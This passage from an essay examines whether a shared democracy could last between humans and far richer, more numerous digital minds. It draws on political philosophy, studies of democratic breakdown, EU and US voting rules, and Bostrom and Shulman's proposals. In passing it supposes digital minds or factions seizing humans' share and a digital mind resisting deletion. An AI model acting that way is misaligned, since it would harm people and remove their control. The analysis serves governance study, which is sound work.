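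Hume's own examples complicate the claim. He says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans felt so superior to the people they called Indians that they abandoned justice and even humanity towards them. He also says that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought that women's charm usually won them a share of men's rights. Only the animals fit his description, since Native Americans fought colonisation for centuries and women later won the vote by organising. In both cases the stronger side had partly created the weakness that it treated as natural. The colonial example also shows that, without justice, a duty of gentleness may do little to protect the weaker side.

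The American philosopher John Rawls kept part of Hume's analysis in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, questions of justice arise among people whose powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest. He asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they would know general facts about economics and psychology, and Rawls argues that they would choose a conception of justice that begins with equal basic rights and liberties. This protects people who turn out to be poor. But since the choosers know they will live among rough equals, they have no reason to choose principles that would protect them if they turned out to be one of Hume's creatures.

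Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, objects that social contract theories leave out animals and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Her alternative, the capabilities approach, bases justice on the dignity of needy, social beings, whether or not they are rational or productive. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum (2018) argues that kindness is a poor substitute for justice because our comfortable lives depend on using animals, and our interest in keeping that comfort easily corrupts our sympathy for them. A theory of justice can correct such self-serving judgements and guide us in unfamiliar cases.

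Nussbaum has the better account of what we owe to others. A person who has a severe stroke does not lose the right to be treated justly. But we can also read Hume's passage as a prediction about how powerful groups will behave, and it could be correct even if the behaviour is wrong. Whether a shared democracy would last depends more on how powerful groups behave than on what they owe to others.

The treatment of disabled people is some evidence that powerful groups will protect people who can't defend themselves. More than 180 countries have joined a United Nations convention that protects the rights of disabled people, including those who could never defend themselves. However, disabled people have relatives who vote, and anyone may become disabled. Rich digital minds would have no human relatives and no fear of becoming human, so they would need some other reason to care about humans.

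A weak group that can't fight can also have leverage if it can leave. Smith, Smith and Codding (2023) review research on humans and other social mammals in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* and find that inequality depends partly on whether subordinates have "outside options", such as joining another group or moving to empty land. Sometimes threatening to leave is enough to get them a larger share. Leaving is less likely to succeed as the population becomes denser. This research concerns gaps within a species, so it doesn't show how one kind of being will treat another, but being able to leave is valuable whatever the species. A digital mind that could move its software abroad would have an excellent outside option, but humans would have a poor one if digital minds owned most of the land and energy.

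Smith and colleagues also note that parents generally pass on material wealth more successfully than skills or social ties. Human families often lose an advantage in ability within a generation or two, but digital minds could pass on skills perfectly by copying themselves. An advantage in ability could then last as long as an advantage in property.

### Would equal rights survive very unequal minds?

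The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom summarise Wikler's argument in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the introduction to a 2009 book that they edited:

1. Societies restrict the freedom of some adults with severe or moderate cognitive impairments. They may stop them from voting, making certain financial decisions or even moving about freely.
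2. Suppose that technology produced a large population whose intelligence exceeded the present average by as much as the average exceeds that of these adults.
3. If the difference in ability justifies the restrictions we impose now, a similar difference might justify the enhanced population in restricting everyone else.

The third step depends on what competence means. If it is relative, an average person becomes incompetent once there are enough cleverer people. If it is a threshold, anyone above it keeps full civic status, however clever the others are. Wikler tentatively concludes that the enhanced could be justified in treating the rest paternalistically, and in some circumstances might even have a duty to do so.

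The threshold view is more plausible. Estlund (2019) argues in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that overriding a person's decision is justified only if someone else would decide better and the person is also insufficiently competent. A brilliant investor has no right to take over the savings of a neighbour who manages them reasonably well.

But this reply supports a right to control one's own life better than it supports a right to vote, since bad votes harm other people. Estlund describes democracy as symmetrical subjection, in which nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power in return. People may have a right to that symmetry. Still, Estlund thinks that if some people would govern much better than others, democrats need an answer to the proposal to give them more votes, and the paper leaves that answer open. Humans could therefore have a strong claim to keep their bank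 accounts but a more disputed claim to keep equal votes.

The threshold could also rise, because how much ability people need depends on how complicated their society is. Digital minds might write contracts and tax laws that only other digital minds could follow. Humans who are competent today would then fall below the threshold, even though their abilities had not changed.

*Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar 2025) describes a more hopeful case. Safe genetic enhancement is available to everyone in a liberal democracy, but many people distrust it and refuse. Over time they fall behind in health, intelligence and income. Bognar sees no reason why the two groups could not keep the same political rights, and points out that many countries already have large differences in health without differences in rights. Relational egalitarians, who care mainly about whether some people dominate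 others, would answer that greater ability would lead to greater wealth and entrenched political power, and that equal rights would not survive.

That answer is a prediction, and Bognar does not try to settle whether it is right. The gap between humans and digital minds would be a harder case than Bognar's in at least two ways. People who refuse enhancement can still choose it for their children, whereas humans might have no way to catch up with digital minds. Enhanced people also have children at the usual human rate, so they could not suddenly outvote everyone else, as digital minds might.

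How a gap in abilities affects democracy may depend largely on which abilities differ. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that enhancement could improve democracy if it made people more tolerant and more willing to debate with opponents. They also consider the danger that a politically skilled elite would use its skills for its own benefit. Developers might be able to give digital minds civic virtues more directly than schools can teach them to children, but a developer who wanted political power would have little reason to do so.

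### Which gaps do people complain about?

Humans already live with many kinds of inequality and ignore most of them. *Unequal Inequality*, a post on Overcoming Bias (Hanson, 2007), lists seven: inequality between species, historical eras, nations, families within a nation, siblings, and the days of one person's life, and inequality in non-financial things such as beauty and popularity. Public debate concentrates on families within a nation, although Hanson thinks this gap is arguably the smallest of the seven. By the figures he quoted, ending inequality within every nation would reduce global income inequality by at most a third, and differences between siblings accounted for three quarters of economic inequality among individual Americans.

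Hanson suggests that our distant ancestors learned to complain about inequality as a veiled threat. Members of a tribe who objected to a neighbour's large store of food were hinting that they might take it. The threat worked only for transferable things within the tribe's reach, so people never developed the habit of complaining about unequal beauty or inequality with distant strangers. The economist Brad DeLong had offered a simpler explanation for the neglect of poor nations, that no realistic policy of the previous 50 years would have moved much of the rich nations' wealth to them. Hanson replies that rich nations could have sent the money if they had wanted to. One reader of the post proposed that inequality bothers people mainly as a sign of unfairness.

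Shared institutions offer another explanation. The families of a nation live under one government, which enforces their property rights and could tax them differently. Germany provides a rough test. East Germans were much poorer than West Germans during the Cold War, but West Germany had no duty to equalise their incomes. After the two states united in 1990, the gap became an issue for a shared budget, and well over €1 trillion went east in the following decades. The people and their assets were much the same as before, so sharing a state seems to have made the difference. The case doesn't refute Hanson, since unification also gave easterners votes they could use to press their demands. It also helped that they had a sense of common nationality, which humans and digital minds would lack.

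Neither explanation covers every case. Hanson's theory better explains why nobody proposes a tax on beauty, even though beautiful and plain people share a government. But it cannot easily explain why people campaign for hens, which threaten no one. The gap between siblings is also less neglected than he implies, because adult siblings usually belong to different households, so a progressive tax narrows the gap between them too.

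If rich digital minds lived under the same government as humans, that government could tax their wealth and transfer it to others. Hanson's theory and the shared-institutions theory both imply that humans would then complain about that wealth. Poor digital minds might get much less attention, especially if their makers had designed them not to complain. Humans would also benefit financially from regarding rich digital minds as fellow citizens who owe taxes and poor ones as another species. Nussbaum warns about this kind of self-serving judgement.

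### Humans and animals

The gap between humans and animals resembles one between humans and digital minds in its size and in how unlike the parties are. Animals own nothing and cannot vote. Farmers decide how many farm animals exist and breed them for traits that suit the owner, much as a company might design digital workers. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year.

None of this has noticeably endangered democracy among humans. Counting Sweden's pigs in its Gini coefficient would raise measured inequality, but it would not make Swedish elections less secure. An extreme gap can therefore coexist with a stable democracy if the weaker side is outside the political community and cannot resist. This is strong evidence against the idea that inequality between kinds of beings must by itself destabilise politics.

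Voters sometimes protect animals anyway. In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Similar laws could set minimum standards for the treatment of digital minds that cannot vote. But such laws usually regulate the use of animals without ending it. People also give dogs far more protection than pigs, although pigs are intelligent too. An animal's protection seems to depend more on what humans want from it than on its abilities. Wild animals can suffer when people clear their habitat to use the land, even if nobody wants anything from the animals themselves. Humans could be harmed in the same way, without anyone intending it, if they competed with rich digital minds for land and electricity.

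The comparison is weaker in other ways. Animals cannot negotiate, go to court or understand a law, whereas both humans and many digital minds could. Animals had no influence over what humans would want, but humans will design at least the earliest digital minds and have a chance to write laws before those minds become powerful. So the animal case is a better guide to the treatment of digital minds that cannot object than to how humans would fare among richer digital minds.

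### Corporations

Democracies already contain very rich artificial persons. A company can own property, make contracts, sue and outlive its founders, and the largest companies are worth trillions of dollars, more than any citizen. A company can also create subsidiaries almost as easily as a digital mind could copy itself. Yet companies have no vote in national elections, and if they did, someone could change the result by registering a few thousand new ones.

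In the City of London, the historic financial district, businesses appoint voters for the local council according to the size of their workforce. If digital workers counted as part of the workforce, a firm could gain votes by starting more instances.

Companies without votes can still have political power. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit how much companies spend on campaigning independently of candidates. A more extreme case is the British East India Company, which won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765 and had an army of about 200,000 by the early nineteenth century. Parliament gradually brought the company under control, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. Parliament could do this because the company depended on a British charter and its directors lived in Britain. The people it taxed in Bengal had no such power over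 it. Denying a rich organisation the vote therefore gives little protection if it controls soldiers and revenue.

The main difference is that a company has no interests apart from those of people. Its shareholders own its wealth, its managers can go to prison, and all of them may vote as citizens, so denying the company a vote wrongs nobody. Many political philosophers think that everyone affected by a decision, or everyone who must obey it, should have a say in it. A digital mind with interests of its own might be entitled to a say that its owner's vote would not provide.

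Corporations are thus a good comparison for a society in which a few humans own the digital minds. They suggest that such a society could stay democratic if voters kept control of corporate charters, taxes and the use of force. The comparison is much less useful for digital minds that own themselves, because no company has ever had to rely on its own vote for protection.

### Unions of states

Unions of states have often had to protect small members from large ones. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta and an economy nearly 200 times as large. But Germany has 96 seats in the European Parliament and Malta has 6, so each Maltese resident has about nine times as much representation as each German resident. In the Council, where national governments vote, most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, and those states must contain 65% of the European Union's population.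 Decisions on taxation generally require unanimity, so Malta alone can block them.

We can apply such rules to a society of 8 billion humans and a much larger number of digital minds. The table includes Poland's 2007 proposal to weight each country's votes in the Council by the square root of its population.

| Voting rule | Human share with 8 trillion digital minds | Human share with 80 trillion |
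|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Nine votes per human | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Square root of each group's population | 3% | 1% |
| Half of all votes for each group | 50% | 50% |

Extra voting weight like that of small states in the European Union barely helps humans, and the copying of digital minds soon cancels it. Only a fixed share of the votes or a veto keeps its value however many digital minds there are. The United States Senate uses fixed shares. California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but each has two senators, and the constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

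Vetoes protect unjust arrangements as readily as just ones. If digital minds were human property when a shared constitution took effect, a human veto could keep them property. If digital minds already owned nearly everything, their veto could prevent redistribution. Belonging to a union also does not guarantee that a member stays democratic. Hungary's democracy eroded while the country was in the European Union. The union can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other governments agree that the member has seriously violated the union's values, and for several years Poland and Hungary protected each other from this finding.

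The member states of the European Union also have their own territories, courts and police, and they can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. Humans and digital minds would more likely share workplaces and computer networks. Bosnia and Herzegovina has tried group vetoes among people who live closer together. Its 1995 constitution also reserves the three seats of the presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against a Roma citizen and a Jewish citizen, who belonged to none of the three groups. An emulation of a human brain could be excluded in the same way by a constitution that recognised only humans and digital minds.

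The differences in wealth are also much smaller than those that Shulman and Bostrom imagine. Average income in Luxembourg is about four times that in Bulgaria after adjusting for prices. No member dominates the union either, since Germany, the largest, has less than a fifth of its people and about a quarter of its economy. The German Empire of 1871 is a closer match. Prussia had about three fifths of the population but only 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, so the smaller states had far more than their share of the votes. But the king of Prussia was also the emperor, who commanded the army in wartime and appointed the chancellor. Prussia could also block any change to the constitution by itself, since that took only 14 votes.

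## Which lessons survive without the statistics?

The smaller states of the German Empire had far more than their share of the votes, but Prussia had the army. We can learn from examples like this without estimating anything. Because the statistical findings about inequality are so hard to apply to digital minds, such examples may be the most useful evidence we have from human politics. But they are easy to cherry-pick, because history contains an example for almost any lesson.

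A qualitative lesson should therefore meet three conditions:

1. It does not depend on an estimated coefficient, so it would stand even if the true value of Rau and Stokes's 0.067 were zero.
2. Its mechanism plausibly works when one of the parties is digital.
3. It has faced counterexamples, and we can say where it stops holding.

It matters why a pattern holds, because the pattern can fail in new circumstances. National wealth, for example, turned out to protect democracies less well from erosion than from coups. In *Democratization During the Third Wave*, Haggard and Kaufman (2016) recount the finding that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. They point out that researchers paid little attention to how wealth protects democracy.

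### What case studies can add

Political scientists can check a mechanism by reading accounts of what happened. If inequality destroys democracies because the rich fight redistribution, histories of democratic breakdowns should show rich people fighting redistribution. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, looked at every change to or from democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets, the Polity index and one by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland. The second counts a country as democratic if it fills its main offices through contested elections that incumbents can lose.

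For each transition to democracy, Haggard and Kaufman proceeded as follows:

1. They identified the decision that ended the dictatorship, such as a general's agreement to hold elections.
2. They asked whether poorer groups, or unions and parties that represented them, had mobilised for redistribution and threatened the rulers' hold on power.
3. They asked whether the rulers gave way because repression was becoming too costly. The usual sign was that mass protest came first and the concession followed.

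If both answers were yes, they attributed the transition to distributive conflict. For breakdowns of democracy, they looked for elites who acted to block redistribution, and for populists who overthrew an elected government while promising more redistribution.

| | Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland | Polity |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions to democracy | 65 | 57 |
| – with distributive conflict | 36 (55%) | 33 (58%) |
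| Breakdowns of democracy | 19 | 20 |
| – elites blocking redistribution | 4 | 8 |
| – populists promising redistribution | 3 | 2 |
| – neither | 12 | 10 |

The counts for transitions include doubtful cases that favour the theory. In Niger, a union and a student organisation protested against austerity and the military ruler gave way, so Haggard and Kaufman included the case. But the union represented 39,000 civil servants, the student organisation represented about 6% of school-age children, and the poor seem to have played little part. Without all such doubtful cases, distributive conflict accounts for only about 30% of transitions. Haggard, Kaufman and Teo (2016), in *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change*, extended the data to 2008 and, with the doubtful cases included, got similar totals of 53% in one dataset and 49% in the other.

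The results on breakdowns are more relevant to a democracy that already exists. Haggard and Kaufman re-estimated Houle's model of democratic survival with a different set of Gini coefficients and found that inequality significantly predicted breakdown, but Knutsen's later estimate using Ginis was far from significant. Even with a significant result, most of the cases did not fit the explanation. In Thailand in 1991, a military faction overthrew a government that was trying to control military spending, when left-wing parties were marginal. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and ruled by decree. Some business leaders objected at first, while about three quarters of low-income people in one survey supported his plan to change the constitution.

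Inequality could still have contributed indirectly. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that it may slow growth and keep countries poor, which leaves them with weak governments. The 19 countries in the first dataset had an average income of only $980 per person when democracy broke down, and 13 of the 19 breakdowns followed a coup in the previous ten years.

Because the study includes only regimes that changed, it cannot show how much inequality raises the risk of democratic breakdown. It leaves out, for example, any democracy in which the rich put up with high taxes for decades. The cases can still show that a mechanism sometimes operates, as in Bolivia in 1980, when a right-wing general seized power before a left-wing president backed by the radical miners' union could take office. They can also refute the claim that democracies break down only in this way. These judgements are partly subjective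 because Haggard and Kaufman coded the cases themselves, although outside experts reviewed their decisions.

### Routes from wealth to power

The best-supported lesson is that the ways resources turn into political power matter more than the size of the gap in resources. In Burundi, for example, the Tutsi minority, about 15% of the population, had long dominated the army, the civil service and the economy. After the 1993 election the country had Hutu presidents, but the army kept an effective veto over them, and a 1996 coup returned a former Tutsi ruler to power. In Haggard and Kaufman's data, Burundi is among the most unequal developing countries by its Gini coefficient and among the least unequal by its distribution of farmland, but neither figure measures control of the army.

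This mechanism should work for digital minds too, because no one, human or digital, can arrest a judge or shut down a power station with money alone. Bostrom and Shulman propose that several groups in society should jointly control any autonomous military or police force, with measures to prevent coups.

However, a large enough gap can create new routes to power. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a society with access to resources in space could outgrow its rivals until they were powerless in any conflict. Coercing them would then be easy, so even a society that had grown peacefully might be tempted to try. Closing known routes also does not fully protect against an organisation rich enough to raise its own army, as the East India Company did.

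### Safety in being needed

A weaker party is safer while the stronger one needs it. General strikes, mass protests and defeat in the Falklands War helped push Argentina's military out of power in 1983. Haggard and Kaufman found that workers' movements joined or led the push for democracy in several fairly industrialised countries, including Brazil, Poland and South Korea. Poor people found it harder to organise in poorer countries, where most of them farmed or did informal work. Unlike the threat of revolt in Acemoglu's model, a strike gives people leverage without requiring them to seize anything.

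Humans would lose this leverage if digital minds did all the important work. But digital minds might not have it either, even if the economy depended on them. Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. To be safe, a weaker party therefore has to be hard to replace as well as useful.

The weaker side also has to be able to withhold what the stronger side needs. American slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and fought a war to keep them, so being needed can be a reason for captivity. Some groups are safe without being useful. Shulman and Bostrom mention the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family as minorities that people protect at considerable expense. Affection and law can evidently replace usefulness, though less reliably, since poachers still kill hundreds of rhinos a year.

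### Losses the strong can bear

Powerful groups are more willing to accept being outvoted when they can bear what they would lose. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) describes the terms on which South Africa's white rulers gave up power in 1994. For five years the outgoing party had a place in the government, and the cabinet was supposed to decide by consensus. White residents of some provinces could veto local policies that affected them, and soldiers, police officers and civil servants were protected from dismissal. Before leaving office in 1990, Chile's military rulers likewise arranged extra Senate seats for their supporters.

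Such a bargain can leave everyone else at a large disadvantage. Albertus and Menaldo report that after two decades of democracy, black South Africans still earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans did.

Reassurance can also fail. Burundi's first Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye, appointed a Tutsi vice president and tried hard not to seem to favour Hutus. But he also wanted to make the army less Tutsi-dominated, and soldiers killed him in October 1993, a few months after he took office. Even when the elite feels secure, a popular president can still bring down a democracy, as happened in Peru.

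Whether a digital mind can bear a political loss might have little to do with money. A rich digital mind could probably afford a tax rise, but it might do anything to prevent a vote to delete it. A shared constitution could lower the stakes by preventing an ordinary majority from ordering deletion, much as many human constitutions restrict the seizure of property.

### Rules made early

Rules that people set before a gap opens are probably easier to keep than new ones are to impose afterwards. At first, people may not know which side they will be on and nobody is strong enough to refuse, but once the gap has opened, the stronger side has to agree to its own restriction. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about factual disputes. People who are each convinced they are right have good reason to support an impartial AI arbiter, but only until it becomes clear whom the arbiter will contradict.

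The historical support for this lesson is weaker. South Africa and Chile show that rules can protect a group after it has lost office, but the groups in both countries were already dominant when they negotiated or wrote those rules. Humans today resemble them in that they can still write the laws, and may be writing them for successors who will be stronger and more numerous.

Early rules can also fail to last. Chile abolished its appointed senators in 2005, only 15 years after the return to democracy. Turkey's generals designed the new institutions and vetoed most of the new parties before the 1983 election, but the one opposition party they had allowed to compete won.

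A rule that does last may turn out to be a mistake. Bostrom and Shulman want early institutions that can regulate dangerous AI, but they warn against making many specific permanent choices, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. These aims conflict, since a rule that later generations can easily correct is also easy for a powerful group to repeal. A sensible compromise would be to entrench a few basic protections and leave the division of wealth open to revision.

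### Bostrom and Shulman's proposals

Among other arrangements for a shared society, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest limiting the mass copying of minds or modifying the rule of one person, one vote. To test whether this would be fair, they imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would then ration births, or make parents put up enough money in advance to meet a child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy.

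Vote-sharing is attractive because it closes a route from wealth to political power and doesn't require anyone to measure inequality. But a company has no vote to share, so minds made by companies would have no vote unless the law gave them one. Limits on copying would also be hard to enforce, because officials would have to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors that report only whether a crime is taking place and then discard their memories of the inspection, but whoever controlled the inspectors would have a great deal of power.

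Another proposal is to guarantee humans a minimum share of resources. Bostrom and Shulman think there is a plausible case for giving every person at least one quadrillionth of everything in the accessible universe, and a weaker case for giving present-day humanity about 10% of it, widely distributed. For 8 billion people, the smaller guarantee adds up to 0.0008% of the total, or 1/12,500 of the larger one, but it could still make every human extremely rich.

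A guaranteed share and limits on copying work better together than either does alone. The share protects humans from poverty but does not give them control over anything in particular. Limits on copying protect human votes, but humans who cannot earn a living would still need the share.

### Could a 0.01% share last?

The division that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% falls between these guarantees. Shulman and Bostrom defend it mainly as a moral hedge, in case we are wrong about whose welfare matters most, and as a bargain that gives each side nearly all of what it wants. Neither argument shows that the division would last, which they acknowledge when they call a stable arrangement "the greater challenge".

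Digital minds as a whole would gain almost nothing by taking the human share, but a small faction would be much more tempted. A faction that owned 0.01% of everything could double its wealth by seizing what humans had. Humans would then depend on other digital minds to stop it.

Other digital minds might step in for selfish reasons, because a faction that got away with robbing humans might rob them next. They would be more likely to step in if humans and digital minds held property under the same laws. If the human share were a special privilege, digital minds could abolish it without making their own property less secure.

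Unequal growth could also shrink the human share without theft. If human investments grew by 5% a year and those of digital minds by 10%, the human share would halve in about 15 years. Keeping it at 0.01% would take repeated transfers from digital minds to humans, and digital minds that no longer needed humans might stop making them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well, want to uphold the arrangement, and design their successors to want the same. If this worked, humans would not need leverage. But no human government has ever been able to choose what most of its future citizens would want, so there is no historical evidence for or against the idea. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's consent, even to a fair arrangement.

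The 99.99% division could therefore be stable, but mostly because of what its designers built into the digital minds. Human history gives more reason to worry, because people who were neither needed nor able to resist have often lost what they had.

### How far weak evidence should move a judgement

Even a lesson that fails the test, such as one that relies on a coefficient, may deserve some weight. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that a large human-digital gap would endanger a shared democracy. A study of human countries then produces a finding that had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. In 100 such situations, the finding would appear in 40 of the 50 where the claim is true and in 10 of the 50 where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 40 of the 50 situations where the finding appears, so the person should now be 80% confident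 in it.

This calculation assumes that the finding applies to digital minds. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that it does, and that otherwise it is uninformative and leaves the person at 50%. The new level of confidence is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance that research on countries applies to digital minds. But they show how much doubt about relevance can weaken a fairly strong finding.

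More research on countries would help very little. If political scientists proved that inequality endangers human democracies, the person's confidence in that finding would rise from 80% to 100%, but their confidence in the claim about digital minds would rise only to 60%. Further studies of countries could not raise it above that, because they would not show whether the finding applies to digital minds. If confidence in the finding stayed at 80% but the chance that it applied to digital minds rose from 20% to 50%, confidence in the claim would rise to 65%. On these figures, we would learn more by finding out whether the mechanisms work the same way in digital minds than by settling the debate about countries.

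A rise in the chance of danger from 50% to 56% would also change few decisions. If a safeguard with few drawbacks, such as joint control of automated police, is worth having at 10%, it is worth having at 50% or 56%. A safeguard that would seriously burden humans or digital minds needs better evidence than a six-point change.
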